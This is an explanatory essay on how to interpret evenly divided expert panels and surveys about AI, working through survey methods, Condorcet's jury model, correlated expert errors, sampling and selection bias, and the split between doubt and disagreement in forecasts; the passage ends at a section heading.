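# What an evenly divided expert panel tells a decision maker about AI

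## What it means for experts to be evenly divided

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues polled researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. One statement was about language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text. Respondents had to agree or disagree that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". 51% agreed and 49% disagreed (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022).

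A panel is evenly split when roughly half its members give each of two opposed answers, but people use the phrase loosely. For example, Michael and colleagues say in their abstract that the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person in all areas) is among the questions that divided the field almost exactly in half, although 58% took one side.

Suppose a minister has to decide whether a language model may answer questions from people claiming benefits, with no clerk reading the replies. An adviser tells her that experts are evenly split on whether such models can understand language. She might take this to mean that there is a 50% chance they can, that nobody knows, or that the word "understand" is too vague to vote on. Michael and colleagues meant their figure for a modest purpose, to stop researchers taking either view for granted when they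 write for one another, and warned that such issues "cannot be resolved by majority vote". Before the minister can use the figure, she needs to know who answered, in what form, and why they differ.

### Surveys, panels and structured elicitation

An open survey takes answers from anyone in a field who hears of it and chooses to reply. Michael and colleagues advertised theirs through a mailing list, Twitter, Slack channels, and flyers and stickers at a conference. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 belonged to the intended group, researchers with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. The published percentages cover only those 327, about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), an overview of the dispute, mistakenly gives the 51% as a share of all 480.

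Other surveys work from a closed list. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote in October 2023 to every author they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before. The survey is usually called the AI Impacts survey, after the Berkeley organisation where several of the researchers work. They offered each person $50, and 2,778 people replied, 15% of those with working addresses. The invitation gave the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI's dangers would have less reason to take part. Each respondent saw a random portion of the questions, so many of the results rest on several hundred answers rather than 2,778.

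A recruited panel goes further, because the organisers choose the members and question them repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts 339 experts who took part in at least one of the first three rounds: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. Since June 2025 the panel has answered five or six questions roughly every month and given written reasons. Returning to the same people shows who changes their mind and when. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contrasts this advantage with the usual weaknesses of one-off surveys.

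The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, surveyed a different kind of expert. It emailed its members and those of an associated network of foreign policy institutes, and received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. CFR reasonably describes the respondents as some 350 foreign policy experts. In the full results, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report that 73% of those who rated themselves claimed good or deep familiarity with international relations, and 39% claimed it with the technical side of AI.

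Expert elicitation in the strict sense is a structured procedure for getting judgements, usually probabilities, from experts. In the Delphi method, for example, experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers, and answer again over several rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions a review that found 13 Delphi studies of AI's future between 2014 and 2024. An even split that remains after these rounds is better evidence of a real disagreement than the same split in an open survey, where the two sides may never have heard each other's reasons.

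### The forms an answer can take

A yes-or-no answer records only which way a person leans. An agreement scale also records something about how strongly, but reports of the results often leave that out. Michael and colleagues gave respondents four options, "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" and "disagree", and deliberately left out a middle one. They told people to pick a "weakly" option even if they had only a slight preference. Respondents who could not judge could give other answers, such as calling the question ill-posed, which the percentages exclude. The 51% therefore combines researchers who feel sure with researchers who lean only slightly.

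A person's credence in a claim is the probability they assign to it, which shows how unsure they are in a way that a yes or no answer does not. Murphy and colleagues asked experts for their credence that AI would, by 2040, solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The median answer was 60%, meaning that half of the experts were at or above that figure and half at or below it. A quarter gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

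The outcome of a single question like this one cannot show whose probabilities deserve trust in general. That takes a record of many forecasts, which can be used to measure a person's calibration, or how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. About 70% of the things to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance come true. LEAP defines in advance what would count as an answer to each question, partly so that its organisers can check accuracy later. Nobody can check the accuracy of a vote on whether language models could understand language, because there is no set date on which the answer will be known.

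Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave half of the respondents years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half probabilities and asked for years. They drew a curve of probability against time from each person's answers, then averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047. Because this figure is an average of everyone's probabilities, it does not mean that half of AI researchers expect such machines by 2047.

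Ranges show how unsure each person is about a quantity or a date. In the spring of 2026, LEAP combined a range with a probability and a year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. On the same assumption, a yes-or-no question about 2050 would have split these experts roughly in half without showing the 80% probability or the range of years.

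CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, used a slider from 0 to 100. One end stands for a world in 2035 where two or three actors can build frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), and the other for a world where dozens can. A position on this scale is easy to mistake for a probability. A mark at 50 might mean that the respondent expected a number of builders somewhere in between, or that they didn't know. A mark near one end does not imply certainty. CFR asked about confidence separately, and Brandt and Segal describe the answers as showing "a high degree of epistemic humility".

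### Three results that look alike

If a panel of 100 experts splits 50 to 50 on a claim, the panel disagrees, but the tally does not show how deeply. The count is the same whether the two halves hold credences of 55% and 45% or are convinced believers and convinced deniers. CFR's slider shows the depth of disagreement better. On who will be able to build frontier AI, 46% of respondents came down on the concentrated side and 54% on the diffused side, and only 10% put their mark between 40 and 60, so these experts do hold clearly different expectations. The 51% from the language survey is much weaker evidence of deep disagreement. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* cites it as evidence of "stark divisions" between two sides. Michael and colleagues, however, checked which opinions tended to go together. They found optimists and pessimists about language models but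 cautioned that individuals do not sort cleanly into those camps.

If all 100 experts say 50%, they agree that they cannot tell, but their average is the same as that of a panel with fifty believers and fifty deniers. A headline that experts put the chance at 50% fits either panel. Grace and colleagues described an argument that AI, once it does nearly all research and development, could within five years make technological progress more than ten times faster, and asked how likely this was to be broadly correct. The median answer was "even chance", meaning 41% to 60%. A median describes only the person in the middle, and the others may be close by or far away on both sides, so this result does not show whether the profession is united in doubt.

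A panel can also divide evenly over whether a risk reaches a stated probability. In one version of a question by Grace and colleagues, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI and that this would end in extinction or some similarly permanent loss of power. An expert who says 12% and one who says 8% fall on opposite sides of that threshold, but they nearly agree, and both think the disaster unlikely. They may well recommend the same precautions to a minister. The result therefore doesn't support a headline saying that half of AI researchers expect AI to wipe out humanity, or that the field is split on whether it will. The share also depends on the threshold chosen. On a broader question about extremely bad outcomes, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave at least 10%.

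All of these confusions arise because a share of people and the chance of an event are both expressed as percentages, and specialists also confuse the two. Murphy and colleagues asked the LEAP experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of how AI had developed. The average answer was 23%. The first version of their report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the institute later corrected the wording. An expert would have answered 23 whether they were nearly certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" or only guessing.

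### Why a panel might divide

The minister's next step depends on why the experts are split. They may form two camps with different models of the world, which is how CFR interprets its own result in its July 2026 summary. One camp expects performance to keep rising reliably with model size, data and computing power, so that frontier AI stays expensive and few can build it. The other expects some breakthrough to make it cheap. If that interpretation is right, it would help the minister to find out which developments would prove one camp wrong, and to have a plan for either being right.

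Experts may also split because they define terms differently. In the full results, Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may not have meant the same thing by the diffusion of frontier AI. That kind of dispute calls for a more precise question. A split may also come from shared ignorance, when people with no real view have to pick a side and do so more or less at random. Then there is little point in studying the two sides' arguments, and the money is better spent on evidence, or on policies that work whichever answer is true. Some questions have no settled answer however much evidence anyone gathers, which is called indeterminacy. A minister who faces such a question should make her rule depend on something else, such as how often the model gives claimants wrong advice.

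Differences in wording can also divide experts' answers. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded rather than by its content. Grace and colleagues got systematically later dates when they gave experts years and asked for probabilities than when they gave probabilities and asked for years. The remedy is to word the question in more than one way before relying on any of the answers.

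Finally, the split may result from who was on the panel. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) found that about 56% of students considered current systems intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers did not, so only a panel of students would have looked fairly evenly divided. The language survey has the same weakness. In it, 61% of respondents in the United States agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% of those in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. If another 200 Europeans had replied and answered as their colleagues did, overall agreement would have dropped from 51% to about 43%.

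## How much evidence a close vote carries

Suppose the minister drops the word "understand" and asks her panel whether the system will give seriously wrong advice to more than one claimant in a hundred. This question has a definite answer. Of 100 experts, 51 say yes and 49 say no. If she makes some simple assumptions about the experts, she can calculate how far this vote should change her mind.

### Condorcet's jury model

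The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the basic case in 1785. In his model, a jury faces a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each juror has the same probability, p, of picking the correct answer, and p is above one half and doesn't depend on which answer is correct. The jurors are also independent, meaning that one juror's mistake doesn't change the chance that another juror is wrong.

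Let h experts say yes and k say no. If the true answer is yes, then h experts are right and k are wrong, and the probability of that exact set of votes is p^h × (1 − p)^k. If the true answer is no, the h experts are the ones who are wrong, and the probability is (1 − p)^h × p^k. Dividing the probability for "yes" by the probability for "no" gives the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

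likelihood ratio = (p / (1 − p))^(h − k)

If each expert is right 60% of the time, p / (1 − p) is 1.5. Each yes vote multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each no vote divides them by 1.5, so opposing votes cancel and only the surplus matters. A 51 to 49 vote has a surplus of two, which multiplies the minister's prior odds, the odds she would have given before the vote, by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If she thought the danger was as likely as not, her odds rise from 1 to 1 to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. If she began at 10%, she ends at 20%. This method counts a hesitant yes as much as a confident one, which is a reason to ask experts for probabilities instead of votes.

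The formula includes the difference between h and k but not the size of the panel. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) compares a jury of 12 voting unanimously with a jury of 1,000 split 507 to 493. The larger jury provides stronger evidence because its margin is 14 votes and the smaller jury's is 12. The table assumes independent experts who are each right 60% of the time.

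| Vote | Margin | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the vote, from a prior of 50% | From a prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 51 to 49 | 2 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 12 to 0 | 12 | 130 | 99.2% | 94% |
| 507 to 493 | 14 | 292 | 99.7% | 97% |
| 510 to 490 | 20 | 3,325 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

Condorcet's formula left out the prior, in effect setting it at 50%. List restored it and found that the evidence from a vote still depends only on the margin. He concludes that a committee that wants to be sure before it acts should require a fixed margin of votes rather than a fixed proportion such as two thirds. If the prior is one in a thousand and the committee wants to be 99% sure, it needs a margin of 29. A panel of 29 would have to be unanimous, but a panel of 600 could reach that margin with 315 votes, or 52.5%.

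### Why a large even split counts against the model

On these assumptions, a vote of 510 to 490 favours the danger being real by about 3,300 to 1, although the percentages are the same as in the 51 to 49 vote. Nobody should accept that figure, because so close a vote would be extremely unlikely whether or not the danger is real. If it is real and experts are right 60% of the time, about 600 of the 1,000 should say yes, and the count will usually fall within 15 or so of that. A count of 510 or fewer would turn up less than once in a hundred million such panels. If the danger is not real, about 400 should say yes, and a count of 510 is even less likely. A 510 to 490 vote should therefore make the minister doubt that the experts are right 60% of the time, or that they are independent. A 51 to 49 vote gives her less reason for doubt, since a real danger would produce 51 or fewer yes votes in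 a panel of 100 about 4% of the time.

Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, call it an embarrassment that the standard model makes a 51% majority in a very large electorate practically as conclusive as a 70% one. They propose using the vote to estimate how reliable the voters are. If a large group of independent voters divides 60 to 40, each voter had either about a 60% or about a 40% chance of being right, and the reader has to decide which is more credible.

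For the vote of 510 to 490, this method implies that the experts are right either 51% or 49% of the time. At 51%, the likelihood ratio drops from 3,300 to about 2.2 in favour of the danger. At 49%, it is about 2.2 against, because the majority is then more likely to be wrong. A minister who thinks both figures are equally likely has learned nothing from the vote. As Goodin and Estlund point out, someone who generally trusts other people's judgement can easily reject the idea that voters are right only 30% of the time, but has much less reason to prefer 50.1% to 49.9%.

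### Ties and lopsided errors

In Condorcet's model, a tied vote has a margin of zero and a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the minister's estimate of the danger. A tie implies a 50% chance only for someone who started at 50%, though people often read it that way whatever their starting point. If one in ten comparable systems had failed in earlier trials, and she knew nothing else, she should put the danger at 10% both before and after a 5 to 5 vote.

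Her prior must not already rest on a guess about what the experts think. If she began at 10% only because she had heard that no expert took the danger seriously, a tie should raise her estimate. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, makes a similar point in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. People have often assumed that nobody working in AI worries about extinction, and finding that many researchers give it a real chance removes that reassurance, even if their numbers are only guesses.

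A tie can also be strong evidence when experts are better at recognising one answer than the other. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, regard this as the normal situation. For example, guilt may be easier to detect than innocence, or harder. Suppose the minister's experts are slow to raise an alarm, so that 70% of them say yes when a danger is real and 10% do when it is not. A yes vote is then seven times as probable if the danger is real (70% against 10%), but a no vote is only three times as probable if it isn't (90% against 30%). Instead of cancelling, one yes vote and one no vote together multiply the odds of danger by 7/3. A five-five tie multiplies them by (7/3)^5, or about 69.

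With these experts, a 5 to 5 tie should raise the minister's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to about 88%. Even four yes votes out of ten would be evidence for the danger, by about 3 to 1. If her experts were instead quick to raise an alarm, saying yes 90% of the time when a danger is real and 30% of the time when it is not, the same tie would be evidence against the danger, by about 69 to 1. She would need a record of how her experts voted on earlier alarms, both true and false, to know which kind she has.

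List shows that the margin alone no longer determines how strong the evidence is when experts are better at recognising one answer than the other. If they are better at recognising safety than danger, a given margin in favour of danger becomes stronger evidence as the panel grows. If they are better at recognising danger, it becomes weaker. Very specific claims can cause the same imbalance. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe that people tend not to accept a highly specific claim even when it is true, because it seemed unlikely from the start. If half of a panel says yes to a detailed prediction, such as a particular kind of accident in a particular year, the yes votes may deserve more weight than the no votes.

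### Experts who make the same mistakes

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that anything that influences several voters at once can make them right or wrong together, even if they never talk to each other. Shared evidence is the main example. If an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera, nearly every juror will get the case wrong, and adding more jurors won't help. AI experts read the same papers and try the same public systems. If a system does much better in demonstrations than it would in a benefits office, those demonstrations will mislead most of the panel.

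Condorcet's model assumes that jurors vote independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong, and it is hard to justify both assumptions at once. Over a wide range of cases, jurors may well be right more often than not, but their votes are not independent, because some cases come with misleading evidence and others don't. Within a single case, with the evidence held fixed, the votes may be independent, but nobody can assume that jurors are more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann replace this second assumption with a weaker one, that helpful cases are more common than equally misleading ones. Larger groups are then still more reliable than small ones, but their reliability levels off below certainty.

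Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, measured what this dependence costs. They considered experts who each estimate a quantity, and whose errors all correlate with one another to the same degree, r. A correlation of 0 means that one expert's error reveals nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they all miss by the same amount in the same direction. The number of independent experts who would be equally informative is

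n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of n experts have a pairwise correlation of r, the panel provides as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. For 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, that is 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8. For 1,000 experts it is 4.98, and a larger panel can't exceed five, because the formula can never exceed 1/r.

Correlations between experts are often well above 0.2. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collect figures from earlier research: 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In one case, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. Forecasts can correlate because they are accurate, so these figures can't be put straight into the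 formula, which needs the correlation between errors. If the errors at *Time* had also correlated at 0.60, the thirteen forecasts would have provided less evidence than two independent ones.

Broomell and Budescu also modelled where such correlations come from. Experts agree more when their information overlaps and they give it similar weight, and less when their judgement is erratic. The overlap in information has the largest effect. The minister will therefore usually gain more from one adviser who has watched benefits offices use such a system than from ten more who have read the same technical papers.

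Clemen and Winkler's formula is for estimates, but it gives a rough idea of how much shared errors weaken a close vote. If 100 experts are worth about five independent ones, each vote counts for about a twentieth of an independent vote, and a margin of two shrinks to a tenth of a vote. With experts who are right 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls from 2.25 to about 1.04. In the 510 to 490 vote, the thousand experts are also worth about five, so the margin of twenty shrinks to a tenth of a vote too, and the ratio falls from 3,300 to about 1.04. When experts share their errors, then, the percentage is mostly what matters after all, and a larger panel with the same percentage adds almost nothing. Shared errors also help explain the 510 to 490 vote, because experts who are usually right can still divide evenly on a question where the evidence they share is poor.

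### How precise the percentage is

A survey also has sampling error, because it reaches only some of the people in a field and a different sample would have given a slightly different result. For a random sample that splits almost evenly, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of people. That is about 10 percentage points for 100 people and 3 for 1,000.

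The 51% in the language survey comes from 327 people, so its margin of error would be at least 5 points even if they were a random sample. The true share of the field could have been from 46% to 56%, so the survey doesn't show which side had the majority. Telling 51% from 50% would take a random sample of about 3,800 of the 6,323 researchers who qualified. CFR's 54% to 46% result on who will be able to build frontier AI has a similar margin, so it is compatible with both an even division among foreign policy experts and an 18-point lead.

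A larger sample gives a better estimate of what the field believes, but it doesn't correct errors the whole field shares. Even if all 6,323 researchers had voted, leaving no sampling error, they could still have shared the same mistake. The margin of error also assumes that every member of the field was equally likely to take part. This isn't true of most surveys of AI experts, and the resulting errors can be much larger than 5 points.

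### How the choice of panel sets the split

Suppose 80% of researchers at AI companies agree with a claim, but only 20% of researchers at universities do. A panel with equal numbers from both groups will report 50% agreement. A panel with three company researchers for every academic will report 65%, and one with three academics for every company researcher will report 35%. All three figures accurately describe their panels, and they differ only because the panels have different mixes of researchers.

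Goodin and Estlund suggest a way to notice when votes follow group membership. They imagine an electorate that is 90% white and 10% black and votes 90 to 10 on a racially charged issue. It is more plausible that the vote followed race than that voters were 90% likely to find the truth. If a panel drawn half from companies and half from universities splits down the middle, the minister should ask for each group's results separately. She can't recover them from a total of 50%, but if she knows they are 80% and 20%, she can work out the total for any mix of the two groups.

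A gap of this kind exists on whether AI will take over AI research. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026): seven from frontier AI companies, four who used to work at one, nine academics, and five from elsewhere in industry and from nonprofits. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Participants said their colleagues tended to think as they did, so inviting several people from the same workplace may add little independent evidence.

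How the minister should treat such a gap depends on its cause, and the people interviewed offered several explanations. One researcher who had left a frontier company said that those inside had watched progress for years and had seen earlier objections fail. If so, company researchers have evidence that others lack, and their votes deserve extra weight. Others said that "deep believers" leave universities to join the companies. In that case, the agreement inside companies partly reflects who applied for the jobs, and adding more company researchers to a panel would mostly repeat one opinion. Skeptics added that companies have an incentive to exaggerate in front of investors. Academics also face pressures. One said that his colleagues equate criticism with knowledge, and another said that people who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, risk looking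 like crackpots.

The interviews can't settle which of these causes matters most. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. They found seven of the 25 through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They also looked for contrarians. Recruiting this way is good for hearing a range of reasons, but it can't show what share of company researchers or academics holds each view.

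A survey of 59 AI safety leaders in February 2026 shows how much the choice of panel can matter. All were due to attend a summit for people who work on existential risks (extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and about three quarters gave 14% or more. A 10% threshold split the AI authors surveyed by Grace and colleagues almost in half on one wording of the question, but a large majority of the safety leaders were above it.

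The two groups also differ on dates. The median safety leader gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, while the AI authors' combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. Some of this difference must come from the two and a half years between the surveys, when AI advanced quickly, and some from the definitions, since the safety leaders were asked about machines that can do more than 90% of jobs and the AI authors about machines that can do every task. But selection is an obvious cause of the gap on extinction. Few people who think AI is harmless make a career out of preventing AI disasters, and the organisers warned that their sample probably leaned towards people convinced that the risks deserve dedicated work.

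The safety leaders may still be right. Many of them have studied the question for longer than a typical AI author, who may work on something unrelated. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI authors are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. But the minister has the same difficulty as with the company researchers, because people who know a subject well often already held strong views about it.

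The make-up of a panel matters even among safety leaders. They were asked whether their community should put more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Their answers averaged −0.14 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more, and those who expected it later leaned towards less, so the near-zero average depends on how many of each group came to the summit.

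### Experts who do not answer

Even when the invitation list is fair, the people who reply may hold different views from those who don't. If one side of a debate is twice as likely to reply as the other, an even split among respondents means that two thirds of the field belongs to the side less likely to reply. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15%. At that rate, if half of the respondents say yes, the true share in the field could be anything from 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on what the 85% who didn't reply think.

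Such extremes are unlikely, and a response rate of 15% is not unusual. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A more recent survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, got 4%. A low response rate would bias the results only if the decision to reply was related to opinions about AI.

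AI Impacts checked whether people who dislike questions about extinction had quit its survey when they reached them. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% got to the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

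The researchers also looked up details about many of the people who had not replied. Women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate, and those who did tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Since women were only about a tenth of the people invited, this can't have moved the results far. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the overall rate. Those who replied expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so the group's lower response rate would have made the results slightly too reassuring.

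The most informative check is whether people who took part because they were already worried raised the median. AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median probability of extinction or a similar loss of power was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so enthusiasts for the subject can't be the reason the median is that high.

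The check works less well for researchers who refuse to take part because they think such questions are not worth asking, since nobody can look up the opinions of people who stay silent. A very small informal poll suggested that this view could explain about a tenth of the refusals, though AI Impacts thinks the real figure is probably lower. The check also covers only the median, not the shares of respondents on either side of a threshold. If the keenest respondents drop out, the median can stay at 5% while the share who give at least 10% falls from about half to well below half.

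## A panel of doubters and a panel of two confident camps

Suppose that instead of counting votes, the minister asks each of her 100 experts how probable it is that the system will give seriously wrong advice to more than one claimant in a hundred, and their answers average 50%. She can't tell from the average alone whether she has a panel of doubters or two confident camps, but she can work out from the individual answers how much of the uncertainty is doubt in each expert's mind and how much is disagreement between experts.

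### Doubt and disagreement on a yes-or-no question

The calculation uses variance, which is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. The outcome counts as 1 if the danger is real and 0 if it isn't. For an expert whose credence is p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for an expert who says 50%, 0.09 for one who says 90%, and zero for one who is certain.

Now imagine picking an expert at random and letting the danger be real with the probability that this expert gave. The overall chance of a 1 is the mean credence, m, so the total variance is m(1 − m). It divides exactly into two parts:

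m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The average of p(1 − p) measures the uncertainty within experts, and the variance of p measures the disagreement between them. The first equals m minus the average of p², and the second equals the average of p² minus m², so they add up to m − m².

If every expert says 50%, the total variance of 0.25 comes entirely from the experts' own doubt. If half say 90% and half say 10%, each expert's own variance is only 0.09. The other 0.16, or 64% of the total, comes from disagreement, because each answer is 0.4 away from the mean and 0.4² is 0.16.

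| Panel averaging 50% | Uncertainty within experts | Disagreement between experts | Share that is disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Half say 55%, half 45% | 0.2475 | 0.0025 | 1% |
| Half say 70%, half 30% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 16% |
| Half say 90%, half 10% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 64% |
| Half say 100%, half 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Answers spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.167 | 0.083 | 33% |

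If half of a panel answers 55% and the other half answers 45%, a vote would split evenly, but disagreement makes up only 1% of the panel's variance. That share is 33% both for the evenly spread panel, which has no camps, and for a panel with two camps at 21% and 79%. The share therefore shows how far apart the experts are, but the minister needs a chart of the answers to see whether they form two groups.

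A few summary figures are a poor substitute for that chart. LEAP's median on the Millennium Prize Problems was 60%, with a quarter of the experts below 30% and a quarter above 81%. Those figures are compatible with a disagreement share anywhere from about 13% to about 63%, depending on where the rest of the answers lay.

### Forecasts of quantities

For a quantity such as a percentage of working hours, a single best guess doesn't show how unsure the expert is. LEAP therefore asks each expert for a median, a figure they think the true value has a 25% chance of falling below, and one they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth probability curve to each expert's three figures and average the curves into one pooled distribution. Its variance is again the sum of two parts, the average variance of the experts' own curves and the variance of the curves' means.

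For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030. A quarter of the experts had a median forecast of 9% or less, and another quarter 30% or more. Individual experts were about as uncertain about their own forecasts, typically giving a lower figure of 9% and an upper figure of 28%. In the pooled distribution, 53% of the variance came from experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and 47% from disagreement among them. For 2025, which was only months away when they answered, disagreement accounted for 35%.

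Across all the questions that allowed this calculation, 49% of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement among experts. A typical forecast would therefore still have been very uncertain if the experts had all agreed on a central estimate. The near-even split does not mean that the panel fell into two halves. Disagreement made up a larger share of the variation on some questions, including 59% for forecasts of how much of the revenue from new US drugs in 2030 would come from drugs discovered by AI.

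The results depend on the curves that Murphy and colleagues chose. They used a beta distribution for quantities with both a lower and an upper limit, and a gamma distribution for quantities with only one. The three figures from each expert do not specify the shape of the curve in the lowest and highest quarters, where extreme outcomes can add a lot of variance. If experts give ranges that are too narrow, as overconfident people do, the calculation also overstates disagreement's share of the variance.

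The calculation also assumes that everyone is forecasting the same thing. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school classrooms because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways, and the calculation would have counted that confusion as disagreement. Some of the remaining disagreement is clearly real. One expert thought that progress since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five years. Another called the progress over the same period immense and expected highly autonomous systems.

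### What economists disagree about

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) collected published forecasts of AI's effect on the economy and concluded that the forecasters' dispute is "about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, they mostly use the same economic reasoning but expect AI to advance at different speeds.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that could test this. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers questioned 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. It described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days. In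 the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The scenarios covered what AI could do, not how widely people would use it.

Respondents gave each scenario a probability. They then forecast economic growth, the share of adults in the labour force and other measures, first overall and then under each scenario. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Their median forecast for annual growth over the five years to 2030 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% if AI advanced rapidly.

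Karger and colleagues could then divide the variance into four parts, because both doubt and disagreement can be about how fast AI advances or about its effects.

| Source of variance in the economists' forecasts | GDP growth to 2030 | Labour force participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's doubt about the economy, given the speed of AI | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy, given the speed of AI | 16.1% | 39.7% |
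| Each economist's doubt about the speed of AI | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the speed of AI | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In the growth forecasts, disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy was about fifty times as large as disagreement about how fast AI would advance. The economists differed over how quickly firms would adopt the technology, whether new jobs would replace lost ones, and how governments would respond. Most of the variance, though, came from each economist's own uncertainty. This uncertainty made up a far larger share of the variance than in LEAP, perhaps because growth has a long record. The survey displayed past figures prominently, and Karger and colleagues suspect that forecasters may have stayed too close to them.

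The comparison needs some care because the survey asked for ranges only overall and for the rapid scenario. The calculation therefore merges the slow and moderate scenarios and counts any dispute between them as a dispute about economics. This can't explain the result for growth, because the median forecasts in those two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart. Even if half of the economists had been certain of slow progress and the other half of moderate progress, their disagreement would have accounted for only about 4% of the total variance.

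The rapid scenario is a bigger problem because it has no upper limit. One economist may imagine AI that barely qualifies while another imagines something far more capable, and the calculation also counts the resulting gap between their answers as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

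The result also depends on who answered. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts the team contacted completed the survey. These economists expected even rapid AI to raise growth by less than a percentage point by 2030, so disagreement about its speed could barely change their growth forecasts. Published views cover a much wider range. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach growth of 18% a year. Karger and colleagues accept that optimists and skeptics in the literature disagree partly because they assume very different AI. Cunningham may therefore be right about the extremes, while the survey better describes the middle of the profession.

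A second panel's answers support the survey's finding. In February 2026, LEAP's experts answered a shorter version of the survey. They gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities, but their economic forecasts were similar.

### What this changes for a finance ministry

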